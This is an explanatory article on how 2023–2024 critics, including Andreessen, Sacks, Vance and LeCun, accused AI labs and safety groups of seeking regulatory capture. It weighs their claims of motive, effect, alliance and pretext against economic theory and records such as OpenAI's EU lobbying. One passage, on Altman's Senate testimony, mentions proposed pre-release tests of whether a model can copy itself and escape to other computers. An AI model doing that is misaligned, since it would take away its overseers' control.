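# Regulatory capture accusations against AI safety advocates in 2024 Republican rhetoric

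## What regulatory capture means and who was accused of it

In 2024 some American Republicans and technology investors argued that AI safety rules would protect large AI companies from smaller competitors. They included JD Vance, then a senator from Ohio, several other Republican senators, the investor David Sacks and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. These rules dealt with severe risks from the most capable AI systems, such as help with building biological weapons, large cyberattacks, or systems that people can no longer control. President Biden had issued some by executive order in October 2023, and a California bill, SB 1047, proposed others. Critics often said they feared regulatory capture, which happens when regulation favors the interests of the industry it governs over the public's.

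Critics accused both frontier labs and safety groups of regulatory capture. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and the best known are OpenAI and Anthropic. Safety groups are non-profits that campaign or do research on severe AI risks. Critics often treated the two as one group, although a company and a charity with nothing to sell may want the same rule for quite different reasons. Economists had studied that difference for decades before anyone applied it to AI.

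### Stigler and the demand for regulation

Many economists in the 1960s believed that governments regulate to protect the public. In his 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation*, George Stigler argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation, and that it then works mainly for their benefit. An industry can profit from the state's power to coerce, which no company has, by asking for cash, barriers against new rivals, limits on substitute products or fixed prices. A barrier to entry is usually more attractive than cash because it keeps the gains among existing firms, whereas cash draws newcomers who share it. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and had not allowed a new trunk line to start since its creation in 1938.

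Stigler argued that voters put up with this because they have little reason to notice it. Quotas on imported oil cost Americans about $5 billion a year in higher prices, but that cost was spread across everyone, so no single voter stood to gain enough to study the matter and act on it. The oil companies had enough to gain, and they could reward politicians who kept the quotas and work against those who did not. Stigler conjectured that a more concentrated industry can put more into such a campaign.

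One part of Stigler's article does not fit well with how critics of AI rules later used this tradition. He observed that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, so they tend to do well when government shares out the benefits. Under the oil quotas of 1959, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 per cent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 per cent. Such regulation protects an industry from outsiders but does not necessarily protect its biggest firms from its small ones, and it is debatable whether an AI startup is an outsider or a small insider.

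The theory also has weaknesses. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article and that his evidence was thin. Stigler found that states with longer railway hauls allowed heavier trucks, and he took this as a sign of railway influence, since trucks threatened railways mostly on short routes. But a sparsely populated state would have long hauls anyway, and less reason to fear heavy trucks on its roads. Within about a decade of the article, the United States had also deregulated airlines and trucking, which is hard to explain if the regulated firms controlled their regulators as firmly as Stigler's boldest sentences imply.

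### Bootleggers and Baptists

Stigler's account largely leaves out people who support a rule because they think it is right. Bruce Yandle's 1983 essay *Bootleggers and Baptists* included them. Yandle, an economist who was then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, had earlier reviewed proposed regulations for the federal government. He had expected companies to welcome the help, but some feared that the reviewers might succeed in getting rid of costly rules.

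Yandle's example is the ban on Sunday sales of alcohol. Baptists campaign for it because they believe that drinking on the Sabbath is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, want it because it closes lawful shops on Sunday without forbidding drinking, which leaves them with customers and no lawful competition. According to Digital Podcast's *Bootleggers and Baptists*, a summary of a talk by Yandle, the bootlegger may even have bought the stock from a shop the day before. Lee, in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters*, adds that the bootleggers' financial interest alone might not have moved a legislature, so they needed somebody with a moral case to make. Yandle says the regulators are content too, because the law is easy to administer.

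The Baptists in this model may be sincere, and right about alcohol. The two groups also don't have to cooperate. According to the Digital Podcast summary, they may never meet or organise and simply want the same outcome. Both points became important when the investor Marc Andreessen used the model in June 2023 to sort the people who were warning about AI, because a listener could easily conclude that Yandle had described a conspiracy.

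### Three uses of the word

In its older academic sense, capture means that firms take control of an agency that regulates them. Posner, in *The Concept of Regulatory Capture* (2014), likens this to a war that the firms win, turning the agency into their vassal. *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a column in the Alpena News, gives the airlines and the Civil Aeronautics Board as an example of capture in this sense. In 2024, the United States had no federal agency with the power to license or block AI models, so anyone who alleged this kind of capture could only be predicting what would happen to an agency that did not yet exist.

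People also speak of capture when a company lobbies for a new law that suits it. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), an opinion piece about the head of Anthropic, describes capture as a dominant company shaping the regulatory process. Timothy Carney, a columnist at the same publication, rejects this use of the word in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, published that September. Carney (2026) argues that big business needs no capture because it is "the father of the regulations" and has custody of them from the start. He still criticises the companies, and his headline goes on to call the result "regulatory robbery". Posner had made much the same distinction, using the word for the subversion of an agency but not for laws that a legislature meant as a favour to the firms.

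Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, count both as capture, and note that Stigler's classic cases were mostly laws passed by state legislatures. The wider meaning is more useful for AI, since the disputes of 2024 were about an executive order and a bill. But Carney's point affects which evidence is relevant. If companies wrote the rule, the evidence is in drafts and lobbying records from before it passed, not in an agency's later behaviour.

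A rule can also entrench established firms by burdening newcomers more, whether or not anyone intended it. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. American law requires proof that a new drug is safe and works, and large companies can bear the cost of that proof far better than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but its compliance costs drove many smaller banks out of business. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, extends the argument to technology in general, saying that from the printing press to ChatGPT, fear of new inventions has led to special laws that tended to entrench established firms. Dickinson would rather leave most new harms to general laws, such as those on fraud and negligence. This argument against safety rules accuses nobody of bad faith, although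 Dickinson also expects large technology companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them.

### What counts as proof

Carpenter and Moss, both of Harvard, wrote after the financial crisis, when writers on the left and right were alleging capture everywhere, usually with little evidence. They define capture as regulation being consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. An accuser should therefore say what the public interest is, in terms that evidence could refute, and show that policy shifted away from it towards the industry's interest. The accuser should also show that the industry intended the shift and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

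Showing that an industry had a motive to capture its regulator, or benefited from regulation, is not enough to prove capture. Carpenter and Moss discuss an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, because the commission in charge of it could be made useful to the railways. The letter shows only what one interested observer predicted, though scholars quoted it for decades as proof of capture. A chief executive telling senators that the AI industry needs regulation is about equally weak evidence.

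Carpenter and Moss raise a similar doubt about the economist W. Kip Viscusi's account of federal limits on cotton dust. Viscusi noticed that large textile companies stopped asking for changes to the limits once they complied with them, and presumed that the companies valued the limits as a barrier to newcomers. That may be true, but American institutions make almost any rule hard to change, and the public may have supported this one. Carpenter and Moss call the Civil Aeronautics Board probably the nearest thing to a demonstrated case of capture, yet even there they find the proof that the airlines caused the policy "elusive".

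The test is demanding, and they admit it may miss real cases because companies rarely leave a record of their intentions. It is also hard to apply to proposals. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, so nobody can show that it shifted policy, and an accuser could at most establish an attempt.

Proof of capture would not settle what to do about a rule. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak when an industry has bent a rule but the public is still better off than with no rule, and they suspect that most capture is weak. An article in ProMarket argues that a rule may also do more harm than good without anyone having captured it.

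Industries can also use their influence to weaken rules or prevent their enforcement, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. In one of their examples, federal banking agencies blocked state mortgage laws from applying to national banks in the years before the financial crisis. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, uses "capture" in this sense and lists the claim that regulation stifles innovation among the most frequent industry narratives. Under this usage, an investor who campaigns against a safety rule is as open to suspicion of capture as a lab that campaigns for one.

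### Four claims that speakers ran together

The 2024 accusations contain four claims: that labs asked for safety rules to hold back competitors, that the rules would entrench incumbents whatever anyone's motive, that safety groups act for or with the labs, and that people exaggerate or invent severe AI risks to justify the rules.

Yandle's Sunday ban shows that some of these claims can be true while others are false. The bootleggers do want the ban for the money, and it does send them customers, so the claims about motive and effect are true. But the claims about alliance and pretext are false, because the Baptists have never met the bootleggers and sincerely believe what they preach.

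Each claim can also be true without the others. A lab might lobby for licences to shut out its rivals, only for legislators to exempt those rivals, so that the lab's motive was real but the rule did not have the intended effect. Dodd-Frank shows that the effect can occur without the motive. A safety group might take a lab's money and lobby with it for a rule that burdens only the largest labs, while both are sincerely and correctly worried, which would make them only allies. A politician might exaggerate a danger to win support for a rule that no lab wanted and that harms no newcomer.

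Since the claims are separate, so is the evidence for them.

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Internal documents or private lobbying that mention rivals; a lab that backs rules only when others bear the cost | A lab that backs rules costing it more than its rivals, or fights rules that would have shielded it |
| Effect | Rules that reach small firms; compliance costs that do not shrink with a firm's size | Exemptions that keep working as the technology changes; steady entry of new firms under similar rules |
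| Alliance | Lab money in a group's budget; joint lobbying; groups that drop a demand when labs object | Groups that campaign for bills the labs oppose |
| Pretext | Private statements that contradict public warnings; forecasts known to be baseless | The same warnings from people with nothing to gain; tests or incidents that bear the warnings out |

Speakers usually made more than one claim at a time. In October 2025 Sacks, by then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner later quoted this line with approval. "Strategy" is a motive claim and "fearmongering" is a pretext claim, and the piece added the effect claim that Anthropic's efforts raised barriers to entry.

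Rebutting one of these claims may not rebut the others. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports a reply from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He said the company tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller competitors, and that many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or level of spending. If accurate, this is a good answer to the effect claim as far as startups are concerned, and some evidence against the motive claim. It does not address whether the warnings are exaggerated, and an exemption for small companies does not help a large rival.

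### Compute thresholds and open-weight models

Much of the argument about the effect of regulation concerned two technical matters. The first was the compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model. Biden's order required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a level that no publicly known model had reached when he signed the order. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Compute thresholds are appealing because developers can estimate a model's training computation before training begins, and because the thresholds at first catch only very expensive projects.

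Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, explains why this may not last. The frontier moves quickly, so a threshold that marks it today will soon cover many more models, eventually including those of smaller firms that may lack the means to comply. A cost condition slows this expansion. SB 1047 applied to models that passed 10²⁶ operations and also cost more than $100 million to train, so cheaper computing alone would not have brought a small firm under the bill. Ball notes that many thresholds would also have missed the newer reasoning models, which were plainly at the frontier but gain much of their ability from additional training after the main run. Ball prefers to regulate the companies at the frontier instead of individual models.

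An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. People in the 2024 debate usually called such models open source. Once the parameters are public, the developer often can't monitor how people use the model, and Ball points out that a malicious user can frequently remove its safeguards with very little computing power. A rule that makes developers responsible for later misuse is therefore a much greater burden for open-weight models than for those kept on the developer's servers. This burden has little to do with a company's size, since Meta, one of the richest companies in the world, released its Llama models this way, while many small startups built their products on models that other companies had released.

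### The labs, safety groups, investors and politicians

Microsoft was the main backer of OpenAI, which released ChatGPT in November 2022. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, citing safety as their reason, and took large investments from Amazon and Google. Google DeepMind and Meta were the other American labs that came up most often. Critics who complained of "incumbents" sometimes meant Google and Microsoft, and sometimes the much younger OpenAI and Anthropic.

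The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety were the most visible safety groups. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, paid for much of the field's research and advocacy. Some people in the safety movement also had ties to the labs. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. The claim that safety groups and labs were allied starts from such ties, though an investment does not show that either side acts for the other.

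Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz run Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in startups, including the French open-weight developer Mistral. The firm uses the term "Little Tech" in contrast to Big Tech. Sacks, also a venture capitalist, co-hosts the *All-In* podcast. Vance had worked in venture capital before entering the Senate. Ted Cruz of Texas was the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee in 2024. Like the labs, the investors had a financial interest in the outcome of the argument.

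### 2023 and 2024 in outline

- **22 March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4.
- **16 May 2023:** Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, proposes a licensing agency for powerful models to a Senate subcommittee.
- **30 May 2023:** The Center for AI Safety publishes a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sign it.
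- **6 June 2023:** Andreessen applies the bootleggers-and-Baptists model to AI.
- **30 October 2023:** Biden signs the executive order on AI.
- **7 February 2024:** Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduces SB 1047 in California.
- **5 July 2024:** Andreessen Horowitz publishes its Little Tech Agenda.
- **8 July 2024:** The Republican platform committee adopts a promise to repeal Biden's order.
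- **11 July 2024:** Vance warns a Senate hearing that rules made at the urging of incumbents could end up favouring them.
- **15 July 2024:** Donald Trump picks Vance as running mate. Andreessen and Horowitz endorse Trump the next day.
- **Late August 2024:** The California legislature passes SB 1047.
- **29 September 2024:** Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes it.
- **5 November 2024:** Trump wins the presidential election.
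- **5 December 2024:** Trump names Sacks as White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency.

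## Sam Altman's 2023 call for licences and the first accusations

Critics who said in 2024 that AI companies wanted regulation for their own protection often pointed to a Senate hearing of 16 May 2023. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which had released ChatGPT six months earlier, told a subcommittee of the Judiciary Committee that the government should license the most powerful AI models. Richard Durbin, the Democrat who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies ever coming before senators to plead for regulation.

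### What Altman asked for

The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), contains several versions of the proposal because several senators asked about it. Altman gave the fullest version when John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, demanded two or three concrete reforms in plain English. Altman said Congress should create an agency that licenses any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the licence away. He also called for safety standards, including tests a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape on to other computers. Independent experts would then check whether the model meets the standards.

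Altman told Mazie Hirono, a Democrat from Hawaii, that he had in mind licences for models approaching artificial general intelligence, not for the models of the time. He said it might take a long time to approach such a system, which could roughly match people across most intellectual work.

When Jon Ossoff, a Democrat from Georgia, asked what a law should cover, Altman said it should not stop innovation by smaller companies, open-source projects or researchers working at a smaller scale. He said the easiest threshold to set would be an amount of computing power, which regulators would have to adjust as algorithms improved. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, such as help create new biological agents or manipulate people's beliefs. Later Peter Welch, a Democrat from Vermont, asked what could go wrong with an agency. Altman said it could impose a burden that OpenAI could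 handle but a smaller company could not. He said the pressure should be on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, but that smaller developers would still have to follow some rules because a smaller model can also do great harm.

The claim that Altman asked Congress to make every startup get a licence is therefore wrong. But a startup that wanted to compete with OpenAI at the frontier would still reach the threshold just as it became a serious rival, and would need the agency's permission from then on. Altman also told Cory Booker, a Democrat from New Jersey, that few companies would be able to train the leading models, and that this had dangers but also benefits, since there would be fewer companies to watch. When Kennedy asked whether anyone was qualified to administer the rules, Altman offered to send recommendations. None of this shows that he wanted to shut out competitors, but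 it could lead a listener to suspect that he did.

Two people at the hearing raised regulatory capture, and both wanted more regulation of AI. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University sitting next to Altman, supported an agency but called capture an obvious danger, warning that Congress might appear to act while achieving little beyond keeping out "the little players". Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, said that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they are supposed to watch. He wanted a law that would let people sue AI companies for harm.

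Lindsey Graham, a Republican from South Carolina, pushed for licences harder than any other senator. He compared building an AI model to building a nuclear power plant, and lost patience with IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, when she said no new agency was needed. At this point people could fear capture and still want strict rules, and there was no Republican position against licensing.

### The "regulatory moat"

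Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group that campaigns for less regulation, objected from outside Congress the same week in *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI*. Investors use "moat" for anything that keeps competitors away from a profitable business. The group argued that compliance costs discourage entrepreneurs from entering an industry, which then becomes more concentrated. It said Altman could easily support licences because OpenAI was already an incumbent with billions of dollars behind it, whereas a promising startup would have a reason to stay below the size at which those costs applied.

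This is mainly a claim about effects. The title also suggests a motive, but the article's only evidence for one is that licences would have cost OpenAI relatively little, which is weak evidence of intent. The article also loosely describes the proposal as a licence to build AI products. Altman's threshold depended on the model, not the company, so a startup could have hired thousands of people and served millions of customers without needing a licence. The group's point still applies in a narrower form, because developers would have had some reason to keep their models just below the threshold.

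Americans for Prosperity also objected to licensing for reasons unrelated to incumbents. It feared that officials would use licences to control speech, and doubted that a conservative search engine would get one for its chatbot. It also noted that four federal agencies had just promised to enforce existing laws against AI companies. Given these views, the group would probably have opposed licensing even if the rules had favoured startups.

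### Andreessen's bootleggers

Marc Andreessen published the most influential version of the accusation, *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), on 6 June 2023. He wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" about AI had reached Washington, according to *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* (Shin, 2023). He divided the people calling for AI rules into Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers, but used the Prohibition of the 1920s as his example instead of Yandle's Sunday ban. His Baptists sincerely believe AI could cause a catastrophe, while his bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of government-approved AI vendors, protected from competition by startups and open source.

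Andreessen wrote that the bootleggers usually win, and that they use the Baptists as cover whether or not the Baptists are sincere or even right. His example was the Dodd-Frank Act. Reformers had wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail", but in his account the big banks took over the legislation and came out much larger.

Yandle's Baptists want nothing for themselves, but Andreessen wrote in the essay that anyone who receives a salary or a grant to "foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger. Later he dropped the "probably" and said that some of the Baptists are bootleggers, because worrying about AI has become a profession. But unlike the chief executives he describes, a safety researcher gains nothing when a startup fails, and could earn the same salary under rules that exempted every startup in the country.

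Alan Jacobs, a humanities scholar, annotated a copy of Andreessen's essay and followed one of the links Andreessen gave as examples of people paid to attack AI. It led to a Stanford group that had described many benefits of AI along with some dangers. Jacobs also remarked that Andreessen grows richer the more AI succeeds and never examines his own motives.

All four claims appear in the essay. The chief executives want protection (motive), the rules would give it to them (effect), paid safety researchers share the benefits (alliance), and the cartel would rest on "incorrect claims of AI risk" (pretext). Andreessen saw that attacking people's motives was not enough, so he also argued against the warnings directly. AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, he wrote, so it has no goals and will not come alive any more than a toaster will. He also complained that the people who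 warn of disaster offer no testable hypothesis. If sound, these arguments show that the warnings are mistaken, but not that anyone gave them in bad faith, and Andreessen himself said that the true believers would pass a polygraph.

Andreessen gave much less evidence about companies. The passage on bootleggers names no chief executive and cites no lobbying. In July he said on one of his firm's podcasts that big companies want "a government-protected cartel", in which nobody could enter the AI business without fleets of lawyers and policy staff, and that they were lobbying for protection from open source as well as from startups. Confino (2023) reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies' that want to regulate* that a spokesperson for Andreessen Horowitz declined to give examples of the companies he meant. Confino also noted that Andreessen sat on the board of Meta,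 which had its own open-weight Llama models to protect.

The essay's remedy goes further than its argument about capture justifies. Andreessen wanted big companies and startups alike to build AI as fast as they could, with no regulatory barriers to open source. But if safety rules are a problem because they burden newcomers, legislators could exempt newcomers, as Altman had proposed three weeks earlier. Andreessen's plan includes no such compromise because he thought the risks were imaginary, so his case for having no rules depends more on his claim that safety was a pretext than on his argument about cartels.

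His firm, a16z, kept using the model. Its *The Precautionary Empire* applies the model to advocacy groups in general, describing them as made up of idealists who think they are protecting the public and opportunists who know they are protecting market share. Non-profits have no market share to protect, so the second description could at most fit some of their donors.

### Gurley, Ng and LeCun

In September 2023, Bill Gurley, a partner at the venture capital firm Benchmark, gave a talk on regulatory capture at the All-In Summit, a conference organised by the podcast that Sacks co-hosts. He drew on Stigler's thesis that industries acquire regulation for their own benefit. The talk was titled "2,851 Miles", the distance between Silicon Valley and Washington, and Gurley said the Valley had succeeded because of that distance. *The not-so-subtle self-interest behind tech warnings not to 'stifle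 innovation'* (Lazzaro, 2023) reports that he received a standing ovation. Other investors then joined him on stage and joked that officials would soon be reviewing code and making product managers fly to Washington to get new features approved.

Gurley's cases came mostly from older industries such as telecommunications and health records. They support claims about motive and effect in those industries and give reason to look for the same thing in AI, but they can't show what Altman or anyone else in AI intended.

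Lazzaro also quotes a more restrained investor, Elad Gil, who thought AI would threaten human existence over the coming decades. Gil still opposed regulating it at that stage, partly because he expected rules to favour big incumbents and partly because he expected the work to move abroad. But he rejected the claim that safety fears were a pretext for protecting those incumbents. Few other critics distinguished so clearly between the effect of regulation and the motive for it.

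Two well-known AI scientists joined in at the end of October, in the days around Biden's executive order. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were stirring up fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open source. He thought licensing would be a terrible result of that fear. Ng was making both the motive and pretext claims in a strong form, since he said companies were creating the fear and not just taking advantage of it.

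Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, replied that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat. He is a good counterexample to the idea that the warnings came from corporate strategy, because he gave up a job at one of the companies that supposedly stood to gain. But his departure is little evidence of what the companies wanted, and some may have welcomed warnings they did not invent.

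Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of lobbying on a massive scale and attempting to capture the regulation of AI. He made the accusation on X in a reply to Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute. He also wrote that Tegmark, Hinton and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio were giving ammunition to those who wanted to ban open research, and that if they succeeded, a few companies would control AI.

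LeCun's version is closer to Yandle's theory than Andreessen's is. He applied the motive claim to the three executives and the effect claim to the rules, but he treated the scientists as sincere people whose mistaken fears were useful to somebody else, which is not an alliance in any ordinary sense. LeCun's employer, Meta, was the large company with the most to lose from restrictions on open models. Neither he nor Ng produced documents about what the labs had said to officials.

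### What OpenAI wanted in Brussels

Such documents did exist for Europe, where legislators were working on the AI Act. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, used freedom of information requests to obtain the European Commission's records of its dealings with OpenAI. Time magazine published the article on 20 June 2023, while Altman was touring world capitals and calling for global regulation.

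The records show that three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022. The employees worried that the law would count general-purpose AI systems as "high risk", a category with strict duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. In September OpenAI followed up with a seven-page white paper arguing that GPT-3, the precursor of ChatGPT, was not a high-risk system in itself, although people could put it to high-risk uses. OpenAI opposed an amendment that would have classed systems as high-risk if their text or images could pass for human work, and said that labelling rules would be enough. It also wanted exemptions for tasks such as drafting job descriptions, and the freedom to update its systems for safety reasons without a lengthy official assessment first.

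OpenAI got much of this. The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023, which still had to be negotiated with the member states, left out the amendment. It gave the makers of powerful general models a shorter list of duties, including risk assessments and disclosure about copyrighted training material. It is hard to tell how much of the change was due to OpenAI, because Google and Microsoft had been lobbying in the same direction. OpenAI told Perrigo that policymakers had asked for its comments and that it supported the aims of the law.

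One reading is that OpenAI was insincere. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told Perrigo that the company asked politicians for regulation and boasted about its safety measures, but refused when somebody proposed making those measures a legal minimum. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had described the same habit at the May hearing, which he chaired, saying that industries claim to favour rules and then dislike every particular rule. Altman strengthened this impression in May 2023 when he told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, though he soon took that back.

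But the documents are equally consistent with OpenAI wanting narrower rules. The European drafts would have put heavy duties on GPT-3 because of what customers might do with it. Altman proposed licences for future models far more capable than GPT-3, and he told senators that existing models would not need them. A person can consistently want strict control of those future models and light rules for systems like GPT-3. The white paper also came eight months before the hearing, so it does not show OpenAI privately contradicting its own proposal. Telling the two readings apart requires knowing how OpenAI responded to a binding rule aimed only at the most powerful models. California proposed such a rule in 2024, SB 1047, and OpenAI opposed it.

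The Brussels documents weaken the claim that OpenAI wanted regulation to protect itself from competitors. A company with that motive should have welcomed heavy duties on every maker of general-purpose AI, since small European developers would have found them harder to bear, but OpenAI asked for lighter ones. Google and Microsoft argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that apply AI to high-risk uses, which are often smaller, and OpenAI's position was close to theirs. That might have moved costs on to smaller firms, but these would mostly have been OpenAI's customers, not its competitors. The records show a company trying to reduce its own obligations. Carpenter and Moss would call this corrosive capture if it worked against the public interest, but it differs from the conduct of Andreessen's bootleggers, who want more regulation.

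### The end of the licensing proposal

The senators who took up licensing presented it as a way to restrain large companies. Hawley and Blumenthal held another hearing in July 2023, with Amodei among the witnesses. *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023) quotes Hawley as saying that he had no interest at all in corporate profits and wanted to protect workers, families and consumers from "massive companies that threaten to become a total law unto themselves".

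In September, Hawley and Blumenthal released a one-page framework for a law. PYMNTS's *US Senators Admit Tech Oversight Failures, Pledge Stronger Approach With AI* reports that it called for an independent body to license AI and for companies to be legally liable for the harm their systems cause. The framework went further than Altman's proposal because it gave GPT-4, a model already on the market, as an example of what it would cover. It also called for strict conflict-of-interest rules to keep the industry from capturing the new body, a danger Hawley had raised in May.

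The industry was divided. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the subcommittee that he supported a licensing agency for advanced AI in high-risk settings and recommended civil aviation as a model. Stigler had also used an example from aviation, the Civil Aeronautics Board, but that board controlled routes and fares and had little to do with the safety rules Smith was praising. William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that governments could regulate how people use AI but not its creation, because developers would go elsewhere. Microsoft was OpenAI's main backer and Nvidia sold chips to nearly everyone, so each man's position also suited his company.

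Congress never enacted the framework, and Altman later turned against the idea. He testified before the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025. When Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be for the United States to require government approval in advance, as Cruz said Europe did, Altman said it would be disastrous. Two years earlier he had told Kennedy that models should have to pass specific tests before release, under an agency that could withdraw a developer's licence.

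The reversal makes it harder to believe the 2023 proposal was sincere, but it doesn't support the claim that the proposal was a plan to shut out competitors. OpenAI had more to protect in 2025 than in 2023. That January, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong open-weight model, the kind of cheap competition that licensing might have held back. A company that wanted licences as a barrier would have had more reason than ever to keep asking for them. But Trump had by then revoked Biden's order and the committee's chairman was openly hostile to prior approval, so asking would have lost OpenAI goodwill and almost certainly achieved nothing. Altman's two appearances suggest a company adjusting to whoever held power in Washington more than one pursuing a consistent strategy of capture.

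## Andreessen Horowitz's Little Tech Agenda

In his 2023 essay, Andreessen accused unnamed chief executives of wanting a cartel. A year later, he and his partner Ben Horowitz built a political programme on the same idea. *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024), published on 5 July, called bad government policy the greatest threat to technology startups. The two men promised to support politicians who helped startups and oppose those who did not, regardless of their party or other views. They endorsed Donald Trump eleven days later.

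### The argument of the July text

Andreessen and Horowitz begin with the weakness of startups. A new company can design something better from scratch, but its rivals have famous brands, existing customers and far more money. Often the rivals can also turn the government against it. They were startups once, but companies that gain power want to keep it, so they "pull the rope ladder up behind them". They go into politics and seek regulatory capture, by which the two investors mean laws that protect existing companies and keep newcomers out. In their account, the government then enforces monopolies and cartels, whose owners no longer have to care what customers think, and the economy stagnates.

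As evidence of stagnation, "The Little Tech Agenda" says that American productivity is growing more slowly than before the 1970s, despite computers and the internet. It also calls high prices in education, health care and housing "sure signs of regulatory capture". This is the weakest step in the argument. Productivity growth slowed over the same half-century in which Apple, Microsoft, Google and Amazon grew from startups into some of the largest companies in the world, so a shortage of openings for startups can hardly be the whole explanation. In housing, the rules that limit building mostly protect existing homeowners, not large builders. The text does not name any company that obtained a rule, or any such rule.

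"The Little Tech Agenda" addresses AI regulation in one line. Andreessen and Horowitz say that agencies used investigations, prosecutions and threats to hobble the blockchain industry, and are now being given permission to do the same to AI. The paper does not mention Biden's executive order or SB 1047, and it names no frontier lab or safety group.

Most of the other complaints don't involve incumbents seeking protection either. The Little Tech Agenda objects to a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains and to pressure on banks to drop certain startups, but neither required a large company to ask for it. Only the complaint that defence procurement favours big suppliers clearly fits the charge that incumbents use government to keep startups out. The paper says government has turned against startups partly on purpose, partly through drift, and partly because startups "do not show up" in Washington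 as big companies do. It therefore makes the motive and effect claims about incumbents in general, without showing that either holds for AI safety rules. It does not make the alliance or pretext claims.

Andreessen and Horowitz also want regulators to stop blocking big companies from buying startups, which works against their argument because a dominant company that buys its challengers becomes more dominant. They could reply that people fund startups partly because they hope to sell them, so fewer sales would mean fewer startups. Even if that is right, an investor's interest here differs from that of someone who mainly wants to weaken incumbents.

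### From startups to AI safety

The founders applied the argument to AI mostly on their own podcast. In April 2024, *Politics & the Future of Tech* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024) discussed why Big Tech's political interests often conflict with a good technological future. On 16 July, *Trump Vs. Biden* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024) compared the candidates on AI, blockchain and taxes, and the founders said they would support Trump. AI policy was one of their three main reasons, but it was not the decisive one for Andreessen. *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that he called Biden's tax proposal "the final straw".

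Andreessen said that Biden's order would create "an OPEC of AI", a reference to the cartel of oil-exporting countries, and asked whether officials were acting out of ignorance or malevolence. He did not answer the question, which concerned the motives of officials rather than labs. His claim about the order's effect went well beyond its reporting rule, which did not require anyone to get permission to train a model.

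Horowitz made a better argument on the podcast, which Masnick (2026), a Techdirt writer and critic of the firm, later transcribed. Citing the founders' meetings at the White House, Horowitz said officials were sure that startups would not matter and that only a few companies would be able to build large models. He thought they had overlooked distillation, a technique for training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, which lets a developer catch up cheaply. If officials design rules for a market of three or four companies, the rules may help produce that market, even if no company lobbies for it.

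Horowitz also compared safety rules to outlawing cars because somebody might one day build an uncontrollable one that drives 500 miles an hour. He said nobody had built anything on the way to a sentient model, while existing models could already tutor children. He added that government should regulate when something happened that needed regulation. But the order and SB 1047 addressed the danger that a model could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, which does not require sentience. Horowitz did not treat all fear of AI as a pretext. He praised Trump for telling the founders over dinner that AI was "very scary" but that America had to beat China.

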